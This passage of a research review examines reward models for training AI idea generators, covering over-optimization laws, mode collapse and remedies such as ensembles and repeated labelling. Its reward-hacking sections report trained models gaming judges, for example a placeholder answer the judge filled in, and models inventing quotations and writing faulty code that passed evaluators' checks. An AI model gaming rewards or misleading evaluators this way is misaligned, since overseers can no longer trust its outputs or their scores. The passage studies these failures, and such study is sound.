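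Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaResearch*, instead used a model trained on peer reviews as a filter. Their system invents algorithms by proposing an idea, writing a program for it and running the program. To save time, a reward model first scores the idea, and the system discards it if the predicted review score is 5.5 or less. The researchers trained this model on 24,445 ICLR records from 2017 to 2024. On 100 papers from the 2025 conference, it correctly predicted whether the average score was above 5.5 in 72% of cases, compared with 65% for human reviewers and 53% for GPT-5. The test included only 100 papers, so chance could explain the model's lead over the humans.

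The filter's record inside the system is less impressive. On a problem about packing circles into a square, it rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 failed when run and 43 worked. Yu and colleagues count this as 71.5% accuracy and note that it matches the 72% on conference papers. But 28.5% of the rejected ideas worked, compared with 28.9% of the ideas that passed the filter, so rejecting ideas at random would have been about as accurate.

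The two rates may cover different parts of the search, and a program that runs isn't necessarily a good one. The filter may still have guided the search towards better ideas, since the full system beat a rival without it on three of four problems. But the filter's accuracy at predicting reviews doesn't seem to have helped it predict which ideas would lead to programs that run.

### Which journal would publish it

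Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the standing of the journal that published a paper as the label. With the help of experts in each field, they divided journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without methods, results or names, and trained models to predict the tier from the pitch. These pitches are more like snippets than any other training data in this section.

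Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best trained model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model reached 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, and 11 leading language models averaged 31.1%. The panel's figure is based on about three votes per pitch and excludes ties. Training one of the smaller models cost about $10 per field.

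Those figures understate the untrained models' ability to judge pitches. Many of the models simply rated pitches too highly, and six of the 11 never put one in the bottom tier. When choosing the better of two management pitches, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after. The proposed loop also compares ideas this way, so this smaller improvement is more relevant.

It is also unclear how much of what the models learned is about the quality of ideas. Journals differ in the topics they publish most and in how authors write for them, and a pitch can preserve traces of both. Gong and colleagues argue that if surface clues were enough, untrained models would have done better. I don't think this follows, because a model can learn during training which clues go with which tier. When the researchers shortened the management pitches further, the GPT-4.1 version's accuracy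 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so the smaller model had apparently relied much more on the wording.

Gong and colleagues criticize citations as a label because they take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and aren't available when someone has to decide whether to pursue an idea. Using journal tiers as the label avoids the delay, but not the bias against unusual work. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers typically appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) than expected. A policy trained to propose ideas suited to top-tier journals might therefore learn to avoid some of the most novel ones. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work.

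### Turning papers into grading rubrics

A published paper can also serve as an answer key. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used papers this way to train a model to write research plans.

A language model reads a paper and writes down the paper's goal, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. The policy gets only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the policy from before training then grades the plan using both the goal and the rubric. It gives credit for an item only if the relevant part of the plan also meets seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward is the share of items that earn credit (0.6 for six out of ten), minus a penalty for breaking the format.

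The grader can be useful even though it is no more capable than the policy, because the rubric tells it what to check for.

To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. Comparisons made only by AI judges would be much weaker evidence that training can produce plans experts prefer.

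The detailed results are more mixed:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is a more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training had made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was poor at noticing wasted effort.

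The experts judged plans for goals that somebody else had chosen, and the researchers explicitly leave judgments of novelty to the scientist who sets the goal. For the malaria problem, a rubric might teach the policy to test the aftershock method on patients whose diagnoses are already known, but it would do much less to help the policy produce the idea of using aftershocks.

Training with the rubric reward also worked better than training on summaries of the papers' solutions. When a smaller model was trained to imitate the summaries, the share of rubric items it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, whereas the rubric reward raised it to 29.7%. The model trained on summaries copied their style, down to the same opening word, but started missing requirements stated in the goal.

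### Predicting the insight that joins two papers

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these methods to the "useful connection" in the proposal. It trains a model to predict the main insight of a later paper from summaries of two earlier papers that the later paper built on.

To create the examples, a language model read each later paper and picked out two cited works whose ideas the paper combined. Another model wrote the combined insight as a standalone statement. The policy, a version of Qwen3-4B, read summaries of the two cited works and made eight attempts at the insight. An AI judge scored each attempt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight, and GRPO used those scores as the reward. When several later papers combined the same two works, the researchers kept the insight from the most cited paper, so citations also influenced this training.

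The training examples were 10,335 papers on computational linguistics from before July 2023. The test used 7,504 later papers from eight fields, including physics, economics and biology. Before training, the model averaged 4.75, which roughly means it found the right topic but missed the main contribution. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, scored about the same. The trained model scored 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and 34% higher when the researchers left out every test paper that shared an earlier source with the training data.

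The researchers used a different AI judge for testing than for training. Two PhD students also compared the trained and untrained models on 30 examples, and the trained model's insight was closer to the real one in 89.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. Qwen3 came out in 2025, though, so its original pretraining data may have included some of the test papers, which would make the test less fair.

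The biggest limitation is that someone has already chosen the two papers. He-Yueya and colleagues mention a classic discovery made through reading, Don Swanson's proposal that fish oil could treat Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood circulation. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others linked Raynaud's to highly viscous blood. The connection is easy to see when the two sets of papers are read together. Similarly, in the malaria example, a model that receives a paper on aftershocks and a paper on relapses already has most of the help it needs. GIANTS trains models to use a promising pair of papers, but finding such a pair remains an unsolved problem.

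A similarity reward may also favor safe guesses. Suppose two papers could lead to four different insights, all equally likely. A specific guess scores 9 if it matches the real one and 2 if it doesn't, for an average of 3.75. A general statement that partly fits all four might score 5 every time, so training would favor it. The trained model doesn't seem to be vague overall, since human raters found its insights conceptually clearer than the untrained model's. But in one published comparison, the untrained model made a bold claim that the two papers didn't support, and the trained model suggested a narrower interaction. The researchers prefer the narrower suggestion, which is reasonable, although nobody tested either idea.

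Training a model to propose high-impact ideas didn't make it good at this task. The smaller generator by Tong and colleagues, which had never trained for the task, unsurprisingly scored well below the GIANTS model even when given both papers. Tong and colleagues' citation judge rated the GIANTS model's insights higher than the untrained model's 68% of the time, so training on similarity to real papers also made ideas look more likely to be cited.

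### Do these methods only reward what a field already accepts?

Citations, reviews and published papers all reward resemblance to work that a field has approved of. The aftershock idea would do poorly under most of them if malaria researchers hadn't yet taken it seriously. The rubrics can reward resemblance very directly. For the goal of improving the manuals that language models read before using software tools, the rubric required the plan to imitate how people learn by trial and error, and to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of a manual. Both requirements look like parts of the original paper's method, so a plan that solved the problem differently would lose points.

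The researchers' main reply is that their models also do well in fields they weren't trained on. Tong and colleagues trained a citation judge only on computer science, and its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Goel and colleagues trained a model on medical papers, and its scores on machine-learning goals improved by 15%, although AI judges did the grading. The GIANTS model improved in all eight fields after training on one.

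Gong and colleagues' results are much weaker. Models trained on management journals averaged only 32–38% in the other seven fields, compared with about 32% for leading models without such training. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, compared with 58.3% when the training data was recent. Some of what the models learn therefore applies only to a particular field and period.

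The models' success in other fields rules out the simplest version of the objection, that they have only memorized which topics are fashionable. They seem to have learned to recognize some general qualities, such as being specific, thorough and widely usable. But the tests in the new fields use the same kind of label, so a model that marks down unfamiliar ideas in computer science could score well in physics by doing the same there.

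The GIANTS test on later papers is a better reply, because those insights weren't in its training examples. Every accepted idea was new once, and a model that could reliably suggest next year's accepted ideas would be very useful. But the reward is highest for ideas people would have had anyway. An idea that nobody else would have had can't match any published paper, so it gets a low reward however good it is.

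Researchers could test the objection with existing data. They could use Wang and colleagues' measure to find novel papers that readers ignored for ten years and then cited heavily, and pair each with a paper that was popular early and soon forgotten. A judge trained only on citations from before the late recognition would then choose between the two papers in each pair. If it usually picked the forgotten paper, developers would know that it had learned the field's early mistake from its training data.

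## When the score rises and the ideas stop improving

A reward model that has learned a field's old mistakes passes them on to the policy from the first update. Training then adds new mistakes, because each update moves the policy away from the kinds of ideas the experts rated, where the reward model is accurate.

Suppose malaria experts give high ratings mostly to snippets that borrow a method from a distant field. This is reasonable for the starting model's snippets if that model rarely mentions a distant field unless it has something to borrow from it. The reward model learns to give higher scores to snippets that mention distant fields, so the policy learns to mention one in every snippet. Soon it proposes diagnosing relapses with bond pricing, birdsong and the physics of glaciers. The reward model's training data had no bad snippets of this kind, so it still gives these high scores,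 although an expert would reject nearly all of them.

Random errors in the scores would do less harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out what happens if each score is the true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, an idea that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but quality still improves as the score rises. In their experiments quality eventually fell, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

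### How far training can go before quality falls

Tracking this with human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model play the human. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from most of those labels, and a policy trained on the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. This formula fitted the gold score well:

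true reward = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger b means that its errors take over sooner. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
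| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The true reward peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b. Beyond that point the policy is worse than before training. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. Halving b to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 20 and raises it from 1.36 to about 5, so a better reward model allows much more training before the true reward starts to fall.

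In these experiments, "true" means rated highly by the gold model. The curve therefore shows whether training produces ideas that the gold model rates highly, but not whether those ratings are correct.

Developers can't find the gold score's peak by watching the reward model's score, because that score keeps rising. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the KL penalty didn't raise the peak. It had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

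Over-optimization can also happen without training. When a program writes n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward follows a similar curve, d(a − bd). Gao and colleagues fitted it for n up to 1,000 and used it to predict results up to 60,000. The Stanford system that picked its ideas from thousands of candidates ran this risk. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the original formula also fits them.

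More ratings help, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did barely better than guessing. That threshold is probably lower for today's larger models, since *TIGER* trained fairly accurate ones on 1,600 ratings per researcher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for what extra comparisons can buy:

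largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

One rule uses the number of comparisons to estimate how much KL divergence developers can allow before further training risks over-optimization. With 2,000 comparisons, the limit is roughly 7.6. With 200,000, it rises to about 12.2, but the largest gain is only 27% higher. These figures leave out a constant for how much the ratings on one request reveal about another. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the rule explained 97–99% of the variation in results.

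Paying experts for a hundred times as many ratings to gain 27% is poor value. But the rule applies to comparisons that are all chosen in advance, and experts can also rate what the policy writes later.

### Fresh feedback with written reasons

Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on two tasks in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and planned the best first experiment for each. Each policy's reward model started from the same model as the policy. In place of a human expert, a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and 4.5 for plans) critiqued each output in detail, then scored it from 0 to 100.

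The researchers first trained directly on the expert's scores to measure how much improvement was possible. This took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They stopped there because further training made the outputs too similar.

The cheaper methods trained the policy on the reward model's scores, collected fresh expert feedback on the policy's latest outputs, updated the reward model and continued. When they taught the reward model through its prompt, they waited for the expert's score to drop before updating. When they fine-tuned it, they updated at fixed intervals. The table shows how much of the possible gain each method recovered:

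| What the reward model learned from | Stories | Expert samples for stories | Plans | Expert samples for plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's instructions only | 8% | Only for checking progress | 39% | Only for checking progress |
| A rubric based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35% | About 3,000 (50 times fewer) | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| A few graded examples per request | About 35% | About 5,000 | No gain | – |
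| Fine-tuning on full critiques, large version | 100% | 20,000, then 10,000 per round (3 times fewer) | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per round |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques, small version | About 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per round (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% | 3,000, then 1,500 per round (10 times fewer) |

Only fine-tuning came close to the full gain. For plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's instructions alone.

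Ye and Benton also trained a reward model for stories on the expert's scores without the critiques. It received as many samples as the large version in the table, but over-optimization set in within 200 training steps in every round. The version trained on full critiques went 800 steps between updates. When they gave the reward model the written feedback without the scores, it recovered about 80% of the gain using as few samples as the small version.

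This matters for the proposal, in which experts only mark the snippets they like. A mark on the aftershock idea doesn't show whether the expert liked the distant field, the low cost or the method's suitability for data on dates. The reward model may learn the wrong reason, and the policy can exploit that error. One written sentence from the expert could make the reason clear. However, the reward model trained on critiques also reasoned in writing before it scored, while the other scored directly. Some of the first model's robustness may have come from this reasoning rather than from the critiques, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

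The evidence for collecting fresh feedback is clearer. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch with each of the story reward models from successive rounds. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. When they taught the reward model through prompts, choosing which outputs to send to the expert worked no better than picking them at random.

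Developers would also need experts to check when quality starts to fall. The point where this happened varied even between runs with the same data. Ye and Benton used about 100 expert samples per check. In the experiments with prompts, the expert worked mostly on these checks and on choosing between prompts.

The small version for stories probably used about 7,500 expert samples. A scientist spending three minutes on each would need 375 hours, and longer if they also wrote down their reasons. The study can't show how well feedback from human experts would work, because its expert was a language model whose scores were also the measure of success. Nobody ran the planned experiments, and Ye and Benton trained each method only once or twice.

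### How polish comes to earn more than substance

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise, and biases such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias part of the score while quality stays flat or falls.

Even a small bias toward persuasive writing can raise the score more than real improvements do. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a real improvement to an idea and 0.3 for each persuasive touch, such as a confident verb or a precise-looking number. If the policy can find a real improvement for one snippet in fifty, the average score rises by 0.02 points. Three persuasive touches in every snippet raise it by 0.9. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called the reward model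 "just a vibe check" that models quickly learn to game.

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, saw scores rise without better ideas while training an idea generator. An AI judge rewarded ideas that matched the abstract of a published paper on the same question. The generator learned to write ideas that were overlong, vague or full of irrelevant detail. It also learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which was given the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that it matched and gave the full reward.

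There is also evidence from people's reactions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For the stories they tried a general reward model, based on chatbot users' preferences, and another based on people's judgments of such answers. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program:

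| | Stories, general reward model | Stories, specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | Up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but they learned to invent supporting quotations and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to try.

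The result became a standard example of preference training going wrong, but it has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model never saw the stories. They report that after they repaired the version with the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions, although the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

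In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that such cuts are common in practice. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check a long text either.

The original experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary preference training. But the reply describes the situation in the proposal rather well. A scientist who rates an untested snippet is much like a reward model that wasn't given the story, because the experiment that would settle the matter hasn't been done yet. Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model with the missing text still left out. Its accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the score went up. This suggests that a policy may learn very little about what is true from ratings given without the relevant facts, even if it doesn't learn to mislead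 anyone.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different setting. Preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions, these increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

### What the remedies achieve

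*TIGER* rewrote every idea in neutral words before scoring it, so that polished writing wouldn't raise the score, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Rewriting also can't remove a needless reference to birdsong, because the reference is part of the idea.

Length limits keep a model from raising its score by writing more, and snippets have a natural limit anyway. But in the tests of training without a reward model, correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. The policy probably shifts to optimizing another feature that raises the score.

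An ensemble is a group of reward models that each score the same idea. If three of them give the birdsong idea 2.0, 1.8 and 0.3, a cautious rule uses the lowest score, because disagreement suggests that the idea is unlike anything in the training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles on picking the best of many outputs, where they improved the final result by up to about 30%, and by up to 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. When the policy was trained, cautious ensembles reduced over-optimization but also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely.

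*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls ensembles impractical, because organizations usually train only one reward model per domain. This objection seems weak for the proposal. The same ratings can train every member of the ensemble, so an ensemble needs more computing but no more expert time. A mistake all the experts make is a bigger problem, because every member will learn it.

Developers can also use a better judge. Salimi and colleagues replaced their single AI judge with two language models that debate each idea and a third that decides. On 177 cases labeled by seven experts, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85% to 100%. But they had used the same cases to refine the judge, so a policy might still learn tricks that don't appear in them.

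Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong AI judge that graded medical and scientific answers against rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Three leading models then checked the rubric items that the model being trained had newly earned credit for. With the weak judge, the share of these items that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met half of a requirement.

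Even training with the strong judge didn't improve the answers overall. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger gap in medical consultations. Training raised rubric coverage by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. An AI judge from the same family as the training judge detected less of the decline than other judges did. Developers should test a trained model with a judge unrelated to the one used in training, and preferably with people as well.

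Repeated labelling has the best record of these remedies. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model's "gold" score in place of human ratings. After one round, the gold score turned negative when training moved the policy too far from the starting model, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained in the fourth.

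Results depend heavily on how developers reuse work from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each new reward model on the ratings from every round, not just the latest. Averaging the old reward models with the new one added little. They also found that an over-optimized policy is hard to repair, so it was safest to restart from the original model each round and train it with the improved reward model. Restarting takes more computing time, but the experts don't have to rate anything twice.

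## Why training on preferences narrows a model's ideas, and attempts to reward originality

Restarting from the original model also restores the variety that training removes. Models trained on preferences tend to repeat nearly the same few answers, a problem known as mode collapse. If most of a thousand snippets contain the same idea, the experts who rate them learn little, and so does the policy trained on their ratings. Part of the problem comes from the training objective.

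### What the objective does to rare ideas

Let q be the probability that the starting model writes a snippet, p the probability that the trained policy writes it, and r its score. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize this average over the snippets the policy writes:

average of [r − β log(p/q)]

The best policy, as noted earlier, multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. To see why, call the resulting probabilities p* = q × e^(r/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes them add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(p*/q) + β log Z. With that in place of r, the objective becomes:

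β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and p* are identical, so p* is the best policy.

Two snippets with equal scores therefore keep their original odds relative to each other, and a snippet that had zero probability under the starting model stays at zero. But language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. With β at 0.1, a one-in-a-million idea would reach about even odds if it scored 1.4 points more than everything else.

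In practice, the policy is limited because it learns only from snippets it has written. Suppose it writes eight snippets per request, as in *TIGER*, and returns to the same request 100 times, for 800 snippets in total. If its probabilities hardly change, it has less than a 0.1% chance of writing an idea that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each snippet, and about an 8% chance of writing a one-in-10,000 idea. Experts see far fewer snippets than the reward model does, so they would almost never rate either idea.

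Repeated rounds of training loosen this limit. Rewarding one snippet that draws on seismology may also make the policy more likely to draw on ecology, so ideas that would almost never appear in the first round can appear in the second. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its starting model, the factor e^(r/β) applies again. If the scores stay the same, two such rounds shift the odds as much as one round with half the β. Restarting from the original model, which Wolf and colleagues found safest, gives up some of this progress.

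Search and retrieval get around the limit by changing the request. Suppose the policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proposing the aftershock idea from the malaria request alone, but a 1 in 10 chance after reading a paper on aftershocks. If a program adds a random paper from another field each time, and one in 1,000 of those papers is about aftershocks, the idea turns up about once in 10,000 tries, which is ten times as often, without any training. An early system, *SciMON* (2023), used retrieval to make ideas less like existing work. It looked up the 20 published ideas closest to a draft, compared their similarity with a threshold, and told the model to make the draft more novel while keeping it relevant.

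Developers can also change the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes some of the lost variety to the standard form of the KL penalty, which favors concentrating on a few high-scoring outputs. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) derives the best policy for several alternatives, including forward KL, which swaps the two distributions inside the divergence. Suppose the starting model writes two ideas equally often, their scores differ by one point, and β is 0.1. The standard penalty makes the better-scoring idea about 22,000 times as likely as the other, while forward KL makes it only about 20 times as likely. This helps if the reward model misjudged the second idea, but it also means the model keeps producing bad ideas. According to the summary of the results in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), forward KL gave the most variety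 but lost accuracy.

### When raters prefer familiar text

So far, two equally good ideas keep their original odds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that real training makes the common one even more common, because raters prefer text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log q

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

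p ∝ q^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

Any bias towards familiar text therefore raises the starting model's probabilities to a power above one. Suppose the DNA idea and the aftershock idea are equally good, and the starting model writes the DNA idea nine times as often. If α equals β, the power is two, so the trained model writes the DNA idea 81 times as often. The aftershock idea's share of the two falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If α and β are both 0.5, the aftershock idea would have to be 1.1 points better than the DNA idea to keep its 10% share.

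To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and checked whether raters found the more predictable answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure predictability, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

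This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable answers, but the preference may be partly justified. A clear answer is easier to predict than a muddled one and also more helpful, even if both are equally correct. The researchers also averaged the log-probability over each answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole text, so developers can't put 0.57 into the formula to find the power for their own model.

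The bias may be much weaker when scientists rate novelty, because those ratings were almost unrelated to predictability in the survey by Bao and colleagues. Training on scientists' willingness to pursue an idea could still favor familiar ideas, because the scientists preferred ideas like their own.

Mode collapse has causes other than preference data. Zhang and colleagues tested one family of models, Tulu 3, at several stages of training by having each version continue poems. They scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the outputs' embeddings. The base model scored 45%. Fine-tuning on example answers, which doesn't use preferences, lowered the score to 21%, and preference training then lowered it to 11%. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that chat templates, the fixed markers that structure a conversation, also restricted what the model wrote, even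 with more random sampling.

### Asking for several ideas at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes with the probability of each, rather than one joke, and can tell the model to choose only jokes with a probability below 10%. A collapsed model tends to answer a request for one joke with its most typical joke. The researchers argue that its most typical answer to a request for a distribution is closer to the range of jokes it learned in pretraining.

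In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. People also rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but more elaborate versions avoided this and improved quality in larger models.

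A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), was less favorable to Verbalized Sampling. It used simple questions with many right answers and allowed up to 100 answers to each. GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers when given the best plain request for all of them at once, but 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. The gap was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 92% and 89%. Asking for many ideas at once is clearly worth doing, but also asking for their probabilities may not add much.

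Zhang and colleagues suggest using the method to generate hypotheses, but their main experiments didn't include research ideas. In the closest experiment, they had models write 1,000 competition math problems, then trained other models on them. Those models averaged 37.5% on three math tests when the problems came from the best version of the method, 34.3% when they came from ordinary lists, and 30.6% when they were written one at a time. This is useful evidence because the tests had right answers, so odd wording alone couldn't have raised the scores.

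### How alike the models' answers are

Using several different models may restore less variety than developers expect, according to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests, based on real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests.

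Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

These figures make the ideas seem more similar than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to one request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. In the same data, they found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest similarity between models, 0.71, is about what one would expect from different ideas.

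Some real sameness remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs did, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. But neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison. In the best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly chose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 15 newer models did so in 80.5% of 750 answers, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might often choose it too.

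The closest evidence on research ideas comes from Chen, Zhao and Cohan, who found that models propose connections between separate lines of work much more often than people do. This may mean that models propose a narrower range of projects.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the metaphor requests, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. One embedding-based measure of variety nearly tripled. The share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, but the effective number of ideas, which gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. A model can evidently vary its wording a lot without producing many more ideas.

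Reward models may add to the sameness by scoring some answers higher than others that are equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were similar in quality. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because random noise accounts for more of the difference in ratings between similar answers. But the training formula amplifies even small errors. With β at 0.1, scoring one of two equally good ideas 0.3 points too high makes it 20 times as likely as the other.

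### Choosing rarer winners

Changing which outputs form a preference pair can preserve variety. Ordinary training often contrasts the highest-scoring output with the lowest. DivPO, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, instead contrasts the rarest output in a high-scoring group with the most common output in a low-scoring group.

Suppose a reward model gives the DNA idea 1.7, the aftershock idea 1.6, the travel question 0 and the neural network −0.3. If the top and bottom groups each cover 30% of this 2-point range, the DNA and aftershock ideas fall in the top group and the other two in the bottom group. Ordinary training would choose the DNA idea as the winner for its extra 0.1 points, while DivPO would choose the aftershock idea because the policy writes it less often. As the loser, DivPO would choose whichever snippet in the bottom group the policy writes more often.

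The researchers first had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model invent people, each with a name, a city of birth and a job. The reward checked only whether the output had the right format. They compared training on a fixed set of pairs with "online" training, which makes new pairs from the policy's latest outputs:

| Training | Distinct names, cities and jobs, as a share of valid outputs | Outputs in the right format |
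|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary, online | 8.5% | almost 100% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO, online | 54.1% | 99.8% |

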